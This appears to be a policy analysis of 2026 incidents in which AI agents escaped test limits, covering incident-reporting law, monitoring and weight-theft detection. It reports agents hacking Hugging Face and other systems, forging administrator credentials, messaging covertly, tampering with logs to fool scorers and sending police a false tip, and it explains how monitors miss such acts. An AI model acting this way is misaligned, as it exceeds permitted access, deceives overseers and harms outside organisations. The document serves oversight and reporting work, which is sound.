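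The delay was about ten days, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. By OpenAI's dates, it was nine days from the start of the intrusion. OpenAI informed Hugging Face on the day it made the connection, so almost all of the delay was in detection.

But OpenAI had received warnings well before the intrusion:

- Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with other agents, and saw agents reaching the internet when they were not allowed to.
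- On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity. Responders traced it to a hacking evaluation, and the on-call staff advised that the evaluation need not stop.
- On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal software service. OpenAI shut the service down and fixed the weaknesses it had found.
- On 7 July, OpenAI resumed its hacking evaluations.

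OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not see the significance of the agents' messages to one another. It concedes that, in hindsight, some of these signals could have triggered an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) more bluntly describes this as a failure to act on several warnings.

Outsiders have checked only part of OpenAI's account. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the events of 7 to 13 July. The history of May and June therefore comes from OpenAI alone. OpenAI has little reason to invent warnings that it missed, but it could have left some out.

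### An Australian health portal and three companies

On 18 June an OpenAI agent got into the Medicare portal of Services Australia, the government agency that handles the country's public health insurance payments. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the event.

How the 84 days divide depends on the exact day in August when OpenAI found out, which is not known. If it was 1 August, OpenAI took 44 days to notice and another 40 to tell the government. If it was 31 August, it took 74 days and then 10. Either way, OpenAI knew for at least ten days before telling the government, so this delay, unlike the one at Hugging Face, requires an explanation of what the company did after it knew, which TechRadar does not give.

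Google's Gemini entered the systems of three companies in May, and Google took roughly four months to confirm it, also according to TechRadar. "Confirm" could mean that Google finished working out what happened, or that it publicly admitted what it already knew. The article does not name the companies or say whether they had noticed the intrusion themselves. It is an opinion piece by the Mitiga co-founder that focuses on victims, so it is weak support for any firm conclusion about Google.

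The dates do affect how to interpret a developer's silence. In July, KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed containment failures, and warned that other developers, including Google, might have had them too. Gemini had entered the three companies' systems about two months earlier.

A long delay can also lead to the loss of evidence. According to TechRadar, companies typically keep the relevant logs for 90 days. Services Australia heard six days before that period ended. If the three companies that Gemini entered did not hear until September, they may already have deleted their records from May.

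### A false tip and 20 visa applications

The tip about a homicide that never happened reached the Philadelphia police on 18 July, during a test. According to Anthropic, the tip was discovered 72 days later, which would be 28 September. The police found out in early October, no later than the 9th, when the press covered the case.

The visa case also began with a test, in which Anthropic gave a model a practice copy of a US government form to fill out. Hoefer reports that when the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted it. It did so 20 times across May and August. The applications were incomplete, and the department processed none of them. It said nobody had compromised its systems.

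Anthropic disclosed the applications publicly in October. Hoefer does not give the dates when Anthropic noticed them or told the government. The model submitted more forms in August, so by then Anthropic had either not noticed the May forms or not fixed their cause.

According to TechRadar, Anthropic blamed its incidents mainly on operational failures and on faults in the harness, the software that connects a model to its tools. In some tests, a misunderstanding with an outside evaluation partner left the machines connected to the internet while the models' instructions described an offline simulation. This helps explain why a model might treat a real website as part of an exercise, but not why Anthropic took ten weeks to find a message to the police.

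### How long each event went unnoticed

| Event | Date | Developer noticed | Notice | Detection lag | Notification lag | Who noticed first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Alert on 19 July; connection made on 20 July | Hugging Face, 20 July | 9 days from the start of the intrusion | Same day | Hugging Face |
| OpenAI agent in the Medicare portal | 18 June | August, day unknown | Australian government, 10 September | 44–74 days | 10–40 days | Unknown |
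| Anthropic model's false tip | 18 July | 28 September | Philadelphia police, early October | 72 days | About 3–11 days | Apparently Anthropic |
| Anthropic model's visa applications | May and August | Unknown | US government, date unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Apparently Anthropic |
| Gemini at three companies | May | Unknown | Google confirmed it in September; notice to the companies unknown | Unknown | Unknown; about four months in all | Unknown |

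The Hugging Face case has the shortest known lag and is the only one in which the victim is known to have raised the alarm. The two companies could compare credentials and server names within hours because Hugging Face had already investigated. In Philadelphia, the police had a tip that looked like any other, so they had no reason to look for an AI developer.

Five cases are too few for an average, and the sample is biased towards short lags because it contains only events that somebody found. An intrusion from May that nobody had discovered by December would already have a longer lag than any in the table, but it could not appear there.

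A strict deadline would have helped most in Australia. If OpenAI had been required to tell the government within 72 hours of finding out, officials would have heard by 3 September at the latest, and possibly as early as 4 August. In Philadelphia, the same deadline would have shortened the wait of 75 to 83 days by at most eight days. The state laws would not have required either notice, even with a lower threshold, because they require developers to report to the state rather than to the victim. The federal guidance does advise developers to notify affected organisations.

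### California's law

Nobody is known to have died or been physically injured in any of the five events, so SB 53's clause on loss of control does not apply. There is also no sign of $1 billion in damage. Only the clause on models that deceive their developers, which has no harm threshold, could still apply.

The Hugging Face break-in comes closest to being a reportable event. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, analyzed the clause within days of OpenAI's announcement. They thought that the agents had arguably used deceptive techniques against OpenAI, and that the exception for tests might not apply because the evaluation was designed to measure hacking, not to elicit deception. The hardest condition to meet was that the incident demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk, since it had injured nobody and caused limited financial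 harm. They concluded that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report, and that the result would be the same under New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 because both define the reportable event identically.

The law's exception covers only tests of deception. KQED overstates it by saying that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

The case for reporting has become stronger since July. Arnold and Llerena pointed out that the public did not yet know whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. In August OpenAI disclosed that agents had forged administrator credentials in its internal systems and disguised their own software under a trusted name. The clause is about techniques that subvert a developer's controls, which are mostly computer systems, so deceiving computers rather than people could still count. OpenAI also called the incident the first known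 case of a group of automated agents attacking without authorisation. SB 53 includes cyberattacks without meaningful human supervision among the ways a catastrophe could happen, so a regulator could argue that the break-in was evidence of increased risk.

OpenAI could reply that entering one company's servers is far less serious than the catastrophes the law describes. It could also say that the agents were using every available means to finish a task, and that forging a credential is ordinary hacking. A careful lawyer could still advise against filing, though with less confidence than in July.

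If the clause did apply, and OpenAI discovered the incident on 20 July, its report was due on 4 August. According to Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, two OpenAI employees spent forty minutes reconstructing the incident at Black Hat, a security conference, on 5 August. They disclosed far more than California's short form requires. Arnold and Llerena had listed questions that a useful report should answer, including how long detection took and whether similar incidents had happened before. OpenAI's technical report answered these two questions on 26 August, although California did not require it to.

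The other four events are easier to exclude. The model in Philadelphia deceived the police, not Anthropic. The model that submitted the visa applications used the wrong website, but nothing in Hoefer's account suggests that it tried to hide this from its developer. In the Medicare and Gemini cases, agents entered other organisations' systems, which the deception clause covers only if the agent also misled OpenAI or Google.

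If officers in Philadelphia had gone to a house because of the tip and somebody had been hurt in the confusion, the event might have become a loss of control causing bodily injury, which Anthropic would have had to report.

It is unknown whether any developer has filed a report with California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives reports through a confidential channel, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. OpenAI could have filed one about the Hugging Face incident even though state officials placed it below the threshold for mandatory reporting. KQED reports that an OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg the company had been in touch with law enforcement and other government authorities, which may or may not include the state office. The state's annual summaries may eventually show that reports exist, but probably not who filed them.

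### The European rules

OpenAI told the European Commission about the Hugging Face incident before it told the public, according to Financial Express' *Europe's stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*, which cites Reuters. Anthropic did the same for three other break-ins that its models had carried out during tests. If OpenAI became aware of its models' involvement on 20 July, the Code of Practice gave it until 25 July to report, so it reported several days before the deadline. But Financial Express describes these briefings as voluntary, and a company may report an event even when the law doesn't require it to.

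Legal commentators disagree about whether the Hugging Face incident had to be reported. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026), published in Lawfare, argues that it was reportable under the AI Act but that future incidents may not be. Küsters, who works at the European think tank cep, thinks even this incident probably falls outside the reporting rules, because the Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and its duty to report serious incidents applies to providers of models already on it. OpenAI was running an internal test, mostly on a model it never meant to release.

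The involvement of GPT-5.6 Sol weakens both of Küsters's reasons. DIGITAL SME's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* points out that the model is a released product available in Europe. Its part in the attack was also more than trivial. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents running it executed code on a Hugging Face production server and retrieved small amounts of private data. The Act's duty concerns the model, and the usual filters are additions to the model. This counts against an argument OpenAI could make, that the version under test was not the product it sells because it lacked those filters.

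The exemption for testing does not cover testing in real-world conditions. MLex (2026) notes that nobody is sure how this applies to a model that escapes from a contained test and affects real systems. OpenAI did not plan a real-world test, but the exemption is meant to leave research alone while it stays in the laboratory, and by 11 July the agents were operating on another company's servers. The better reading is that the exemption stopped protecting OpenAI at that point, though only a court can settle the question.

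Under the AI Act, the incident must also have caused a listed harm. Only serious harm to property plausibly fits, and the damage to Hugging Face may not have been serious enough. The case for reporting is stronger under the Code, which OpenAI has signed. According to act legal, the Code's five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches covers cyberattacks as well as stolen weights. So Herbosch's claim about the Hugging Face incident holds up reasonably well for a signatory, though it depends on the Code as much as on the Act.

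His claim about the future can be tested by imagining the same attack without GPT-5.6 Sol. Hugging Face would have suffered nearly the same damage, because the unreleased model carried out the main chain of the attack. But no model on the European market would have been involved, so OpenAI could have relied fully on Küsters's argument. Such a case is plausible because developers usually test their most capable models before release, often with safeguards switched off.

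A future incident might also involve a released model but no obvious harm. Researchers found that OpenAI agents had passed messages to one another on a dormant German-language wiki for two months in the spring, in roughly 18,000 posts. Nothing was stolen. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reports that no clear reporting deadline applies to such an event. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) compares the wiki episode with each harm on the AI Act's list and finds no good match.

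Accounts conflict over whether OpenAI reported the wiki episode. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, confirmed in early September that it had, but would not say when. Later that month, Euractiv reported in *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* that it had not. Regnier's confirmation is the stronger evidence because it comes from a named official, but it does not resolve the contradiction.

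Euractiv's main finding is better supported. A Commission spokesperson told it that OpenAI had filed no formal report on another episode in May, when agents targeted RubyGems, an online software registry. Independent researchers say the agents tried to exploit a security flaw there. OpenAI says they performed harmless tasks and collected public information, and that it could not confirm the researchers' claim. There was probably nothing to report if OpenAI is right. But if the researchers are right, an incident resembling the early stages of the Hugging Face attack has gone without a formal report, and what Herbosch warned about has already happened.

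The Medicare and Gemini intrusions could count as serious cybersecurity breaches under the Code, depending on whether the models were on the European market and how deep the access went. An intrusion into an Australian portal doesn't fit the Act's own list well, because the fundamental-rights item covers only obligations under EU law. The false tip and the visa applications caused none of the listed harms and breached no computer system, so they were almost certainly not reportable.

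By November the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents they had had, where these had affected the EU, and what they had changed in response, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. A complete set of reports might have given it this information.

### The federal definition

The federal definition of a control incident came after all five events, but it fits them far better than either binding regime does.

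The Hugging Face break-in meets every part of it. OpenAI had instructed the agents to hack only the targets in the test, and the agents defeated controls meant to keep them there. The Medicare and Gemini intrusions probably meet it too. TechRadar counts them among the unauthorised actions that developers disclosed from training and evaluation, but the answer depends on the agents' instructions, which TechRadar does not describe.

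The false tip is a strong candidate for a control incident, because the agencies give contact with outsiders as an example and a false report of a killing can send armed officers to somebody's door. Hoefer thinks the visa applications also look like a control incident, but they may not count as "significant". One incomplete form that nobody processed seems trivial, but 20 of them in a live government system, months apart, suggest a fault that the developer had not controlled. An operator that scored each form separately might not report any of them.

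| Event | SB 53 | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Federal control incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Arguable under the deception clause | Probably reportable for a Code signatory, since a released model took part | Yes |
| Medicare portal | No, on the known facts | Possible, as a cybersecurity breach | Probably |
| False tip to police | No, without an injury | Almost certainly not | Very probably |
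| Visa applications | No | Almost certainly not | Probably, if the forms count together |
| Gemini at three companies | No, on the known facts | Possible, as a cybersecurity breach | Probably |

A rule limited to models entering outsiders' computer systems without instruction would cover the incidents involving Hugging Face, the Medicare portal and the three companies. It would probably miss the tip and the visa applications, because the models sent both through channels open to the public. A legislature that wanted those reported would also need to cover false or unauthorised submissions to public bodies. Such submissions are still easier to recognise than a "significant" act.

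The federal definition would also have applied before the attack on Hugging Face, because a control incident does not have to affect an outsider. The agents' unauthorised internet access in May would probably have qualified. Their takeover of OpenAI's internal software service, which OpenAI's responders discovered on 5 July, almost certainly would have. If reporting had been mandatory within New York's 72-hour deadline, a report on the takeover would have been due on 8 July, three days before the intrusion at Hugging Face began. Under the seven-day deadline in Rep. Nathaniel Moran's bill, it would have been due on 12 July, a day after the intrusion began.

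An official who received that report on 8 July could not have warned Hugging Face, because nothing yet identified it as a target. OpenAI also believed it had fixed the problem. But the official could have asked why OpenAI had restarted its hacking evaluations on 7 July, and whether anyone had read the messages the agents were leaving for one another.

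## Detecting loss of control in time to report it

OpenAI discovered its agents' break-in at Hugging Face through a 19 July alert about other activity by the agents inside OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI says this activity played no part in the break-in. Without that alert, OpenAI might not have learned of the break-in until Hugging Face, which had found the name of an OpenAI server, contacted it.

A developer has four main ways to notice that an agent has gone outside its limits. The developer can search logs of the agent's actions, use software to review the agent's steps and stated reasoning, place decoys, or hear from an outsider.

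### What each method can find

Logs can record every command an agent runs, every file it opens and every connection it makes to another machine. Simple rules applied to these logs can raise an alert within minutes. On 27 June one of OpenAI's security tools raised an alert because something inside the research systems was checking for open connections, a common early step in a break-in. Agents had taken administrator control of an internal software service the day before.

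Such rules find only the patterns that somebody thought to look for, and a log rarely shows why an agent did something. If an agent downloads a customer list, the entry looks the same whether or not its task required the list. According to ExecutiveGov, NIST's report on its May 2026 workshop on AI incidents (IR 8621) describes a similar gap, in that ordinary monitoring of networks, devices and accounts may not capture changes in a model's behaviour or unauthorised actions by agents. One of the workshop's technical priorities was therefore to record activity in the agent's reasoning as well.

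Automated review can fill part of this gap. Another AI model reads the agent's steps, along with the reasoning that many models write out before they act, and flags anything that looks wrong. It can detect an agent planning to email a stranger, which may break no technical rule, perhaps before the agent sends the email. A person could get the alert within minutes if the review runs alongside the agent, but it could take weeks if the developer reviews old sessions in batches.

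In July, OpenAI's agents were running without the automatic review that the company uses in its products. OpenAI says its production safeguards would have detected the Hugging Face incident as unsafe. This is plausible, but one incident judged in hindsight is little evidence of how often the safeguards miss unsafe behavior. The claim also makes the decision to run without them harder to defend. Blocking hacking requests would have spoiled the test, but a monitor that only raised alerts would probably not have changed the models' scores.

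A decoy, or "canary", is a fake password, file or server that no agent has a reason to touch. A single touch is therefore strong evidence that an agent has gone where it shouldn't, and a person can know within minutes. Backup programs and curious employees will occasionally cause false alarms. The larger weakness is that a decoy gives no warning of an agent that goes somewhere else. Decoys would not have detected the false tip that a model sent to the Philadelphia police, because the model sent it through a channel open to everyone.

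Outsiders may notice what an agent does to them even if all the developer's monitors fail. But to alert the developer, they have to suspect that an AI agent is responsible, work out whose it is, and reach someone at that company who takes them seriously. Hugging Face and OpenAI needed a week after the attack ended to connect it with OpenAI's agents. Outsiders also cannot report an event that stays inside the developer's systems.

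Even a well-informed outsider may not know where to send a complaint. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a NIST report also known as AI 800-4, quotes a workshop participant who didn't know where to report a model's behaviour, as opposed to an ordinary security flaw. The federal guidance of October 2026 advises developers to set up channels for incoming reports, which should be one of its cheaper recommendations.

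### Why people find out late

Agents produce far more text than anyone can read. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counts about 1,200 agents on the unsanctioned message board between 7 and 13 July. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that they exchanged more than 70,000 messages. A person reading one message every ten seconds, six hours a day, would need 32 working days to read them all, and the messages were only a small part of what the agents wrote and did.

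Rao and colleagues describe the same difficulty in products already in use. Drawing on three workshops that NIST ran in 2025 and on 87 papers, they list the problem of scaling up human monitoring during a rapid rollout among the main barriers. Developers therefore have to let software choose what the human monitors read.

Much of what agents do wrong also looks like ordinary work. OpenAI had given its agents a shared login to a service for downloading software packages. In May some of them began using it to leave each other notes, including one that asked other agents to upload a missing file if they found it. They did not have to break into anything, so a rule for detecting break-ins would have missed this. The shared login probably also made it harder to tell which agent had written what. Saul (2026), who manages an incident response team at Amazon Web Services, advises companies to work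 out in advance where a compromise could be mistaken for "normal" behaviour.

During a hacking test, an attack looks like normal work. OpenAI's on-call staff let the evaluation continue after the June alert, although responders had learned that agents were leaving messages and using the software service to move around the network. OpenAI did not discover the full extent of the takeover until eight days later, after the agents had used the service so heavily that it stopped working. A participant in NIST's workshops had described this weakness a year earlier, saying it was unclear what the plan was once a monitor found an anomaly.

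Staff can also be wrong about whether a test is connected to the internet. Some of OpenAI's research tasks allowed internet access and others didn't, so the same connection could be a breach for one agent and routine for another. A test that should be offline is much easier to monitor, because any outside connection is a sign of trouble. At Anthropic, models' instructions described an offline simulation, but the machines were online. An automatic check of outgoing traffic would probably have revealed the mistake in the first run.

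When an agent works for a customer, the records of what it did may be split between companies. The agent's developer usually has the record of its steps, while the customer has the logs of the accounts, databases and cloud services it used, as TechRadar points out. If the agent deletes a file, the developer may see only the command it sent, and the customer only that the file disappeared. HSToday's *CISA and Partners Release Guide to Secure Adoption of Agentic AI* lists "obscure event records" among the risks that governments see in agents.

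Combining the records takes time, and sometimes the law or a contract prevents it. Logs may contain personal data that a company cannot share without consent, and a developer may have promised business customers not to share their data. MeriTalk reported that participants in the May 2026 workshop also saw a conflict between keeping prompts and outputs for investigators and protecting the sensitive information in them. They wanted contracts to include audit rights, incident notice and commitments to preserve evidence. These terms would help customers and business partners, but not someone who has no contract with anyone involved and whose website an agent has entered.

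Investigators often cannot confirm an incident by running the task again, because an agent may behave differently each time. Suppose an agent misbehaves in one run out of 100, and an engineer who doubts an alert repeats the task 20 times. There is about an 82% chance (0.99^20) that all 20 runs look fine, so the engineer may well close the alert as a false alarm. Repeating the task is almost useless for behaviour that occurs once in 100,000 runs. The original record may then be the only evidence, so the federal guidance calls for operators to preserve the model's weights, environment and logs to the extent an investigation needs them.

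The agent's stated reasoning is useful evidence, but it isn't a reliable record of why the agent acted. A model generates its reasoning like any other text, and that text can leave out or misdescribe what led to an action. Rao and colleagues cite research that found early promise in monitoring this reasoning but called for more work on how to do it well.

Other records can be unreliable too. Greenblatt reports that the agents in the Hugging Face case tried to tamper with logs in an effort to trick the software that scored their test. According to noze, METR found that 7% of the transcripts it examined were spoofed. To identify the spoofed transcripts, an investigator would need records that the agents could not alter.

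Some models can act to avoid notice. The NIST report on deployed systems says that models have sometimes detected that they were being tested, so they may behave differently in ordinary use. If they do, a monitor that performs well in a developer's tests could perform worse on the real events a reporting law is meant to cover.

Staff who take an alert seriously may still need a long time to explain it. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days' work in total at OpenAI's offices on an incident the company had already been investigating. According to The Decoder, METR acknowledges that a full investigation of causes could take weeks or months, though a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner. A first report to a government needs only those facts.

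### The federal advice on detection

The federal guidance of October 2026 first tells operators to define each agent's security boundary and permitted actions, since monitoring requires something to compare the agent's behaviour with. It then tells them to monitor the model, its harness, the machine it runs on and the network, according to National Law Review. The agencies also recommend decoys.

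The guidance treats monitors as possible targets. Agents should have no access to monitoring software or logs, and operators should assume that anything an agent writes could contain an attack on the model that reviews it. According to The Vanguard USA, operators should also try to defeat their own monitors, using both people and AI systems, and have a policy for shutting agents down when a monitor fails or something tampers with it. A shutdown policy is particularly valuable because operators can't tell from a lack of alerts whether a monitor is broken or nothing is wrong.

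Mitiga's co-founder objects in TechRadar that the guidance's list of things to monitor leaves out accounts and permissions. An agent acts through these, and other systems record their use independently of the agent. OpenAI's experience partly supports his objection. Unusual activity involving accounts and roles triggered its alert on 19 July, and on 20 July its responders removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created. A rule that flags every new administrator account is simple to write, but it would miss an agent that uses only the access its operator gave it.

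After an incident, the guidance tells operators to check that their strengthened controls would have caught it, for example by replaying the agent's steps. This is sensible, but replaying one incident would not necessarily reveal how agents could cause another. OpenAI resumed its hacking evaluations on 7 July after blocking the routes that agents had used before, and agents reached the internet again the next day. They later got past the network controls through a weakness that OpenAI had not known about.

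The guidance mainly covers training and evaluation. For AI products already in use, Rao and colleagues describe problems without prescribing solutions, and one of their workshop participants complained that "it's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how." NIST plans to examine how its guidance on managing logs should change for AI, but it has set no deadlines for this work, according to MeriTalk.

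### How often monitors are wrong

A monitor's miss rate is the share of real incidents that it fails to flag, and its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless runs that it flags by mistake. A developer can count false alarms as its staff review flagged runs, but it cannot count misses in the same way because the monitor did not flag them for review.

Testers usually estimate how many incidents a monitor misses by planting some and counting how many it catches. The resulting miss rate covers only the kinds of incident the testers invented, and it may be too low if real agents do things the testers didn't think of. Monitoring practitioners seem to pay little attention to this uncertainty. A participant in the NIST workshops called measuring and recording it "extremely important and underappreciated, in fact, ignored."

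OpenAI's timeline gives a rough idea of how well monitoring worked in practice, but it can't be used to calculate a miss rate. A team noticed some of the agents' notes about two weeks after the first note. The alert that eventually led to Hugging Face came 11 days after agents regained internet access on 8 July. But an alert came within a day of the June takeover, so a better alarm would have done little about that delay.

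Access to information also affects what investigators can find. Rao and colleagues describe an exercise in which teams tried to discover a model's hidden objective. Success depended heavily on having samples of the model's training data, and the team without them failed. The exercise tested human investigators rather than an automatic monitor, but it suggests that outside evaluators may miss things a developer's own staff could find.

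### One million runs

Even an accurate monitor can produce mostly false alarms when real incidents are rare. Suppose a developer runs agents one million times and 10 of the runs are real incidents. Its monitor catches 90% of incidents and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless runs. These rates are invented, but they make the arithmetic easy to follow:

- Real incidents flagged: 10 × 0.9 = 9
- Harmless runs flagged: 999,990 × 0.001, or about 1,000
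- Share of alerts that are real: 9 ÷ 1,009, or about 0.9%

A reviewer would have to read about 112 alerts, on average, for each real incident. If each alert takes half an hour, reading all of them would take about 505 hours. Five reviewers who each spend six hours a day on alerts can together read 60 a day, so they would need 17 working days. If the alerts are in random order, they would reach the first real incident after about two days and the last after about 15.

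The next table shows how changing the monitor affects the delay, with the same five reviewers.

| Monitor | Real incidents flagged | False alarms | Time to review all alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 9 | About 1,000 | 17 working days |
| Catches 99%, wrongly flags 0.1% | About 10 | About 1,000 | 17 working days |
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 0.01% | 9 | About 100 | 2 working days |
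| Catches 60%, wrongly flags 0.01% | 6 | About 100 | 2 working days |
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 0.1%, then a second automatic check keeps 90% of real alerts and 5% of false ones | About 8 | About 50 | 1 working day |

Cutting false alarms shortens the delay greatly, while catching more incidents barely changes it. But developers often cut false alarms by making the monitor less sensitive, which may make it miss more incidents, as in the fourth row. A second automatic check looks like the best option, though it leads to about one more missed incident. The calculation assumes that the second check makes different mistakes from the first, which is doubtful if both use the same model. The federal guidance recommends using models from outside the agent's own family to check the facts of an incident, and the same precaution would make sense here.

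The pace of the runs matters as much as the total. If the million runs take place over 20 working days, the monitor produces about 50 alerts a day, and five reviewers can keep up. If they take place over five working days, it produces about 200 a day, and the backlog grows by 140 each day the developer keeps up that rate. To prevent this, the developer would need 17 reviewers or would have to slow its agents down.

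Real incidents may be about as rare as in this example. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 runs of its hacking evaluations and found three in which models broke into real organisations' systems, according to The Space Lab's *Trump’s White House Is Testing OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google* (2026). That is about 21 in a million, twice the rate in the example. Hacking tests are riskier than most uses of agents, so the rate in ordinary office work is probably much lower, and false alarms would then outnumber real incidents by even more.

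At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, those 141,000 runs would have produced only about 141 false alarms, or less than three days' work for the five reviewers. A delay of months is therefore not necessarily due to the number of alerts. Anthropic carried out its review after another company's incident gave it a reason to look. The review covered only hacking evaluations, which may be why it missed the false tip Anthropic's model sent to the Philadelphia police in July.

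An unread alert probably doesn't start a reporting deadline. In the example, each alert has less than a 1% chance of being real, which is far short of the "reasonable belief" that starts the 72 hours in New York's law. The last real incident could wait three weeks for a reviewer, and the developer could still meet the deadline by reporting it within 72 hours of the review. A regulator would discover that delay only if the report gave both the time of the alert and the time somebody read it.

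## Detecting weight theft in time to report it

A thief who copies model weights leaves the original in place, so a check for missing or damaged files would find nothing wrong. An agent that breaks into a company or sends the police a false tip, by contrast, leaves evidence that an outsider might notice.

### Why theft looks like normal work

Developers routinely copy weights. Every group of machines that runs a model needs its own copy, and engineers make others for backups, tests and further training, so an alert for every copy would soon be useless. Some copies are also hard to monitor. According to *Security*, a talk published by the AI safety group FAR.AI, developers sometimes still keep weights on researchers' own machines and laptops.

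Most later work on the problem starts from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a RAND study by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues. Its advice, as SecurityWeek summarises it, focuses heavily on limiting and controlling access to the weights. This is mainly meant to prevent theft, but it also makes theft easier to notice. If only 20 people may open a file, rather than 2,000, someone can telephone the account's owner after an odd access at 3 a.m. and ask whether they were working late.

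Even a short list of permitted users doesn't help much when the thief is using a permitted account. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) describes an intruder who used the valid credentials of Fireworks AI, a company that runs AI models for other businesses, to read driver's licence data in a cloud environment that Uber had built for Fireworks. Uber says its alerts never fired. A monitor that flags only forbidden access would miss the theft of model weights in the same way.

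The Uber case also shows that the problem extends beyond the developer. The weights may be stored by a cloud company that rents out the machines, or by a partner that sells access to the model. That company then holds some of the records, and the developer may have to wait for it to notice a theft and share the news. The reporting deadlines don't start during that wait.

### What each signal can prove

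Access records show which account opened a file, when, and from which machine. They can prove that the account read the weights, but not that its owner was at the keyboard or that the data then left the company. Single entries rarely look suspicious, so useful evidence often comes from combining several. Hugging Face's monitoring found the July intruder by correlating signals in its server logs, according to The Indian Express' *Hugging Face confirms data breach by AI agent*. A decoy, such as a fake file labelled as the weights of an unreleased model, also helps detect theft.

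Records of outgoing traffic show how much data left and where it went, though encryption usually hides the contents. If an account reads a two-terabyte file and about two terabytes then leave for an address the developer has never used, theft is the most likely explanation. But developers also legitimately send files of this size to their cloud hosts, so they need an accurate list of approved transfers to tell these transfers from theft.

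A colleague's report can arrive before any weights are taken, and it can name a person. It is weak evidence by itself, because a colleague may misread innocent behavior. Staff may also warn about security weaknesses that would allow a theft without knowing of one. The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*, which carries a Reuters investigation, reports that some employees argued for years that outsiders, including foreign governments, could obtain sensitive information with relative ease. OpenAI says it does not store its weights in the shared code repository that most of these complaints concerned.

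An intelligence agency may be able to see that a thief has the weights, which no developer can do. The agency could therefore have proof of possession, while the developer might receive only a warning that a foreign group has one of its models, with no date and no explanation of how the agency knows. Investigators may still learn from that warning where to search. Whether it gives the developer a "reasonable belief" under New York's law would depend on how specific it was.

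The strongest evidence of theft is a copy of the weights that turns up somewhere else. It proves that the weights got out, but not when or how, and it appears only if whoever holds it publishes it, sells it or is careless. A foreign intelligence service would not publish or sell its copy, so that copy would surface only through carelessness.

### How past leaks came to light

The two best-known leaks came to light this way. In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of models whose weights it gave to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, someone posted a public download link for the weights on 4chan, an anonymous message board, so Meta did not need to detect the leak itself.

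In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a model called "miqu" to Hugging Face. Users noticed that its answers resembled those of a model from Mistral, a French developer that sold access to that model but had not published its weights. Within days Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked an older Mistral model. The leaked file was a compressed, watermarked copy.

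As far as anyone knows, neither leak needed a break-in. Both became public quickly because the leaker wanted other people to have the model, so they are almost no help in estimating how long a theft would go unnoticed if the thief kept quiet.

The case of a former Google employee is a better guide to quiet theft. In January 2026, a federal jury convicted him of stealing thousands of pages of confidential AI information on behalf of China. The 2024 indictment dates his first uploads to May 2022. Google found them about 19 months later, at the end of 2023, when it learned of his role at a Chinese company and searched his network history. The records had existed all along, but nobody had a reason to check them. He took documents about chips and software rather than weights, which are much larger files and might have attracted attention sooner.

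The clearest public case involving weights in 2025 and 2026 is the breach at Fireworks. The company found someone misusing its internal credentials on 6 October 2026 and began telling customers the next day. In its first notice, Fireworks said it had detected no unauthorised access to customers' models or datasets, according to the Taiwanese news report *警惕AI資安風險* (林, 2026). On 9 November, 34 days after discovering the misuse, it said the same breach had affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts, according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026).

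"Incomplete models" could mean parts of a file or models still in training, and "affected" does not necessarily mean that a complete copy was taken. Nothing suggests that the weights belonged to a frontier model, so the state laws probably would not apply even without their injury condition. Greig (2026) reports in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* that investigators blamed a financially motivated criminal group. Fireworks linked the attacks to a wider trade in hijacked access to AI models, so the weights may not have been the main target.

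The timing still matters for reporting rules. A first report written in early October would have said, in good faith, that no models were affected. Under New York's law, which makes amended reports optional, officials might never have received the correction. Fireworks' customers also waited for information. Notion, a software company, says it heard of the incident on 2 November and learned four days later that intruders might have reached its own customers' data.

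Fireworks was much faster to detect a second breach, in which intruders came through an outside cloud provider. They reached its development machines on 24 October, and Fireworks noticed the same day, according to Инк, a Russian business magazine. The company was already investigating the first breach, which probably made its staff more alert.

No leading developer is known to have lost a complete frontier model in these two years, but outsiders have come close. According to the Reuters investigation, researchers from the security company Hacktron AI got into OpenAI's shared code store in July 2026, and another company, Cathedral Systems, said it had reached Anthropic's internal chat channels in October. The public knows about both cases because the intruders talked about them.

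### Matching a copy to its source

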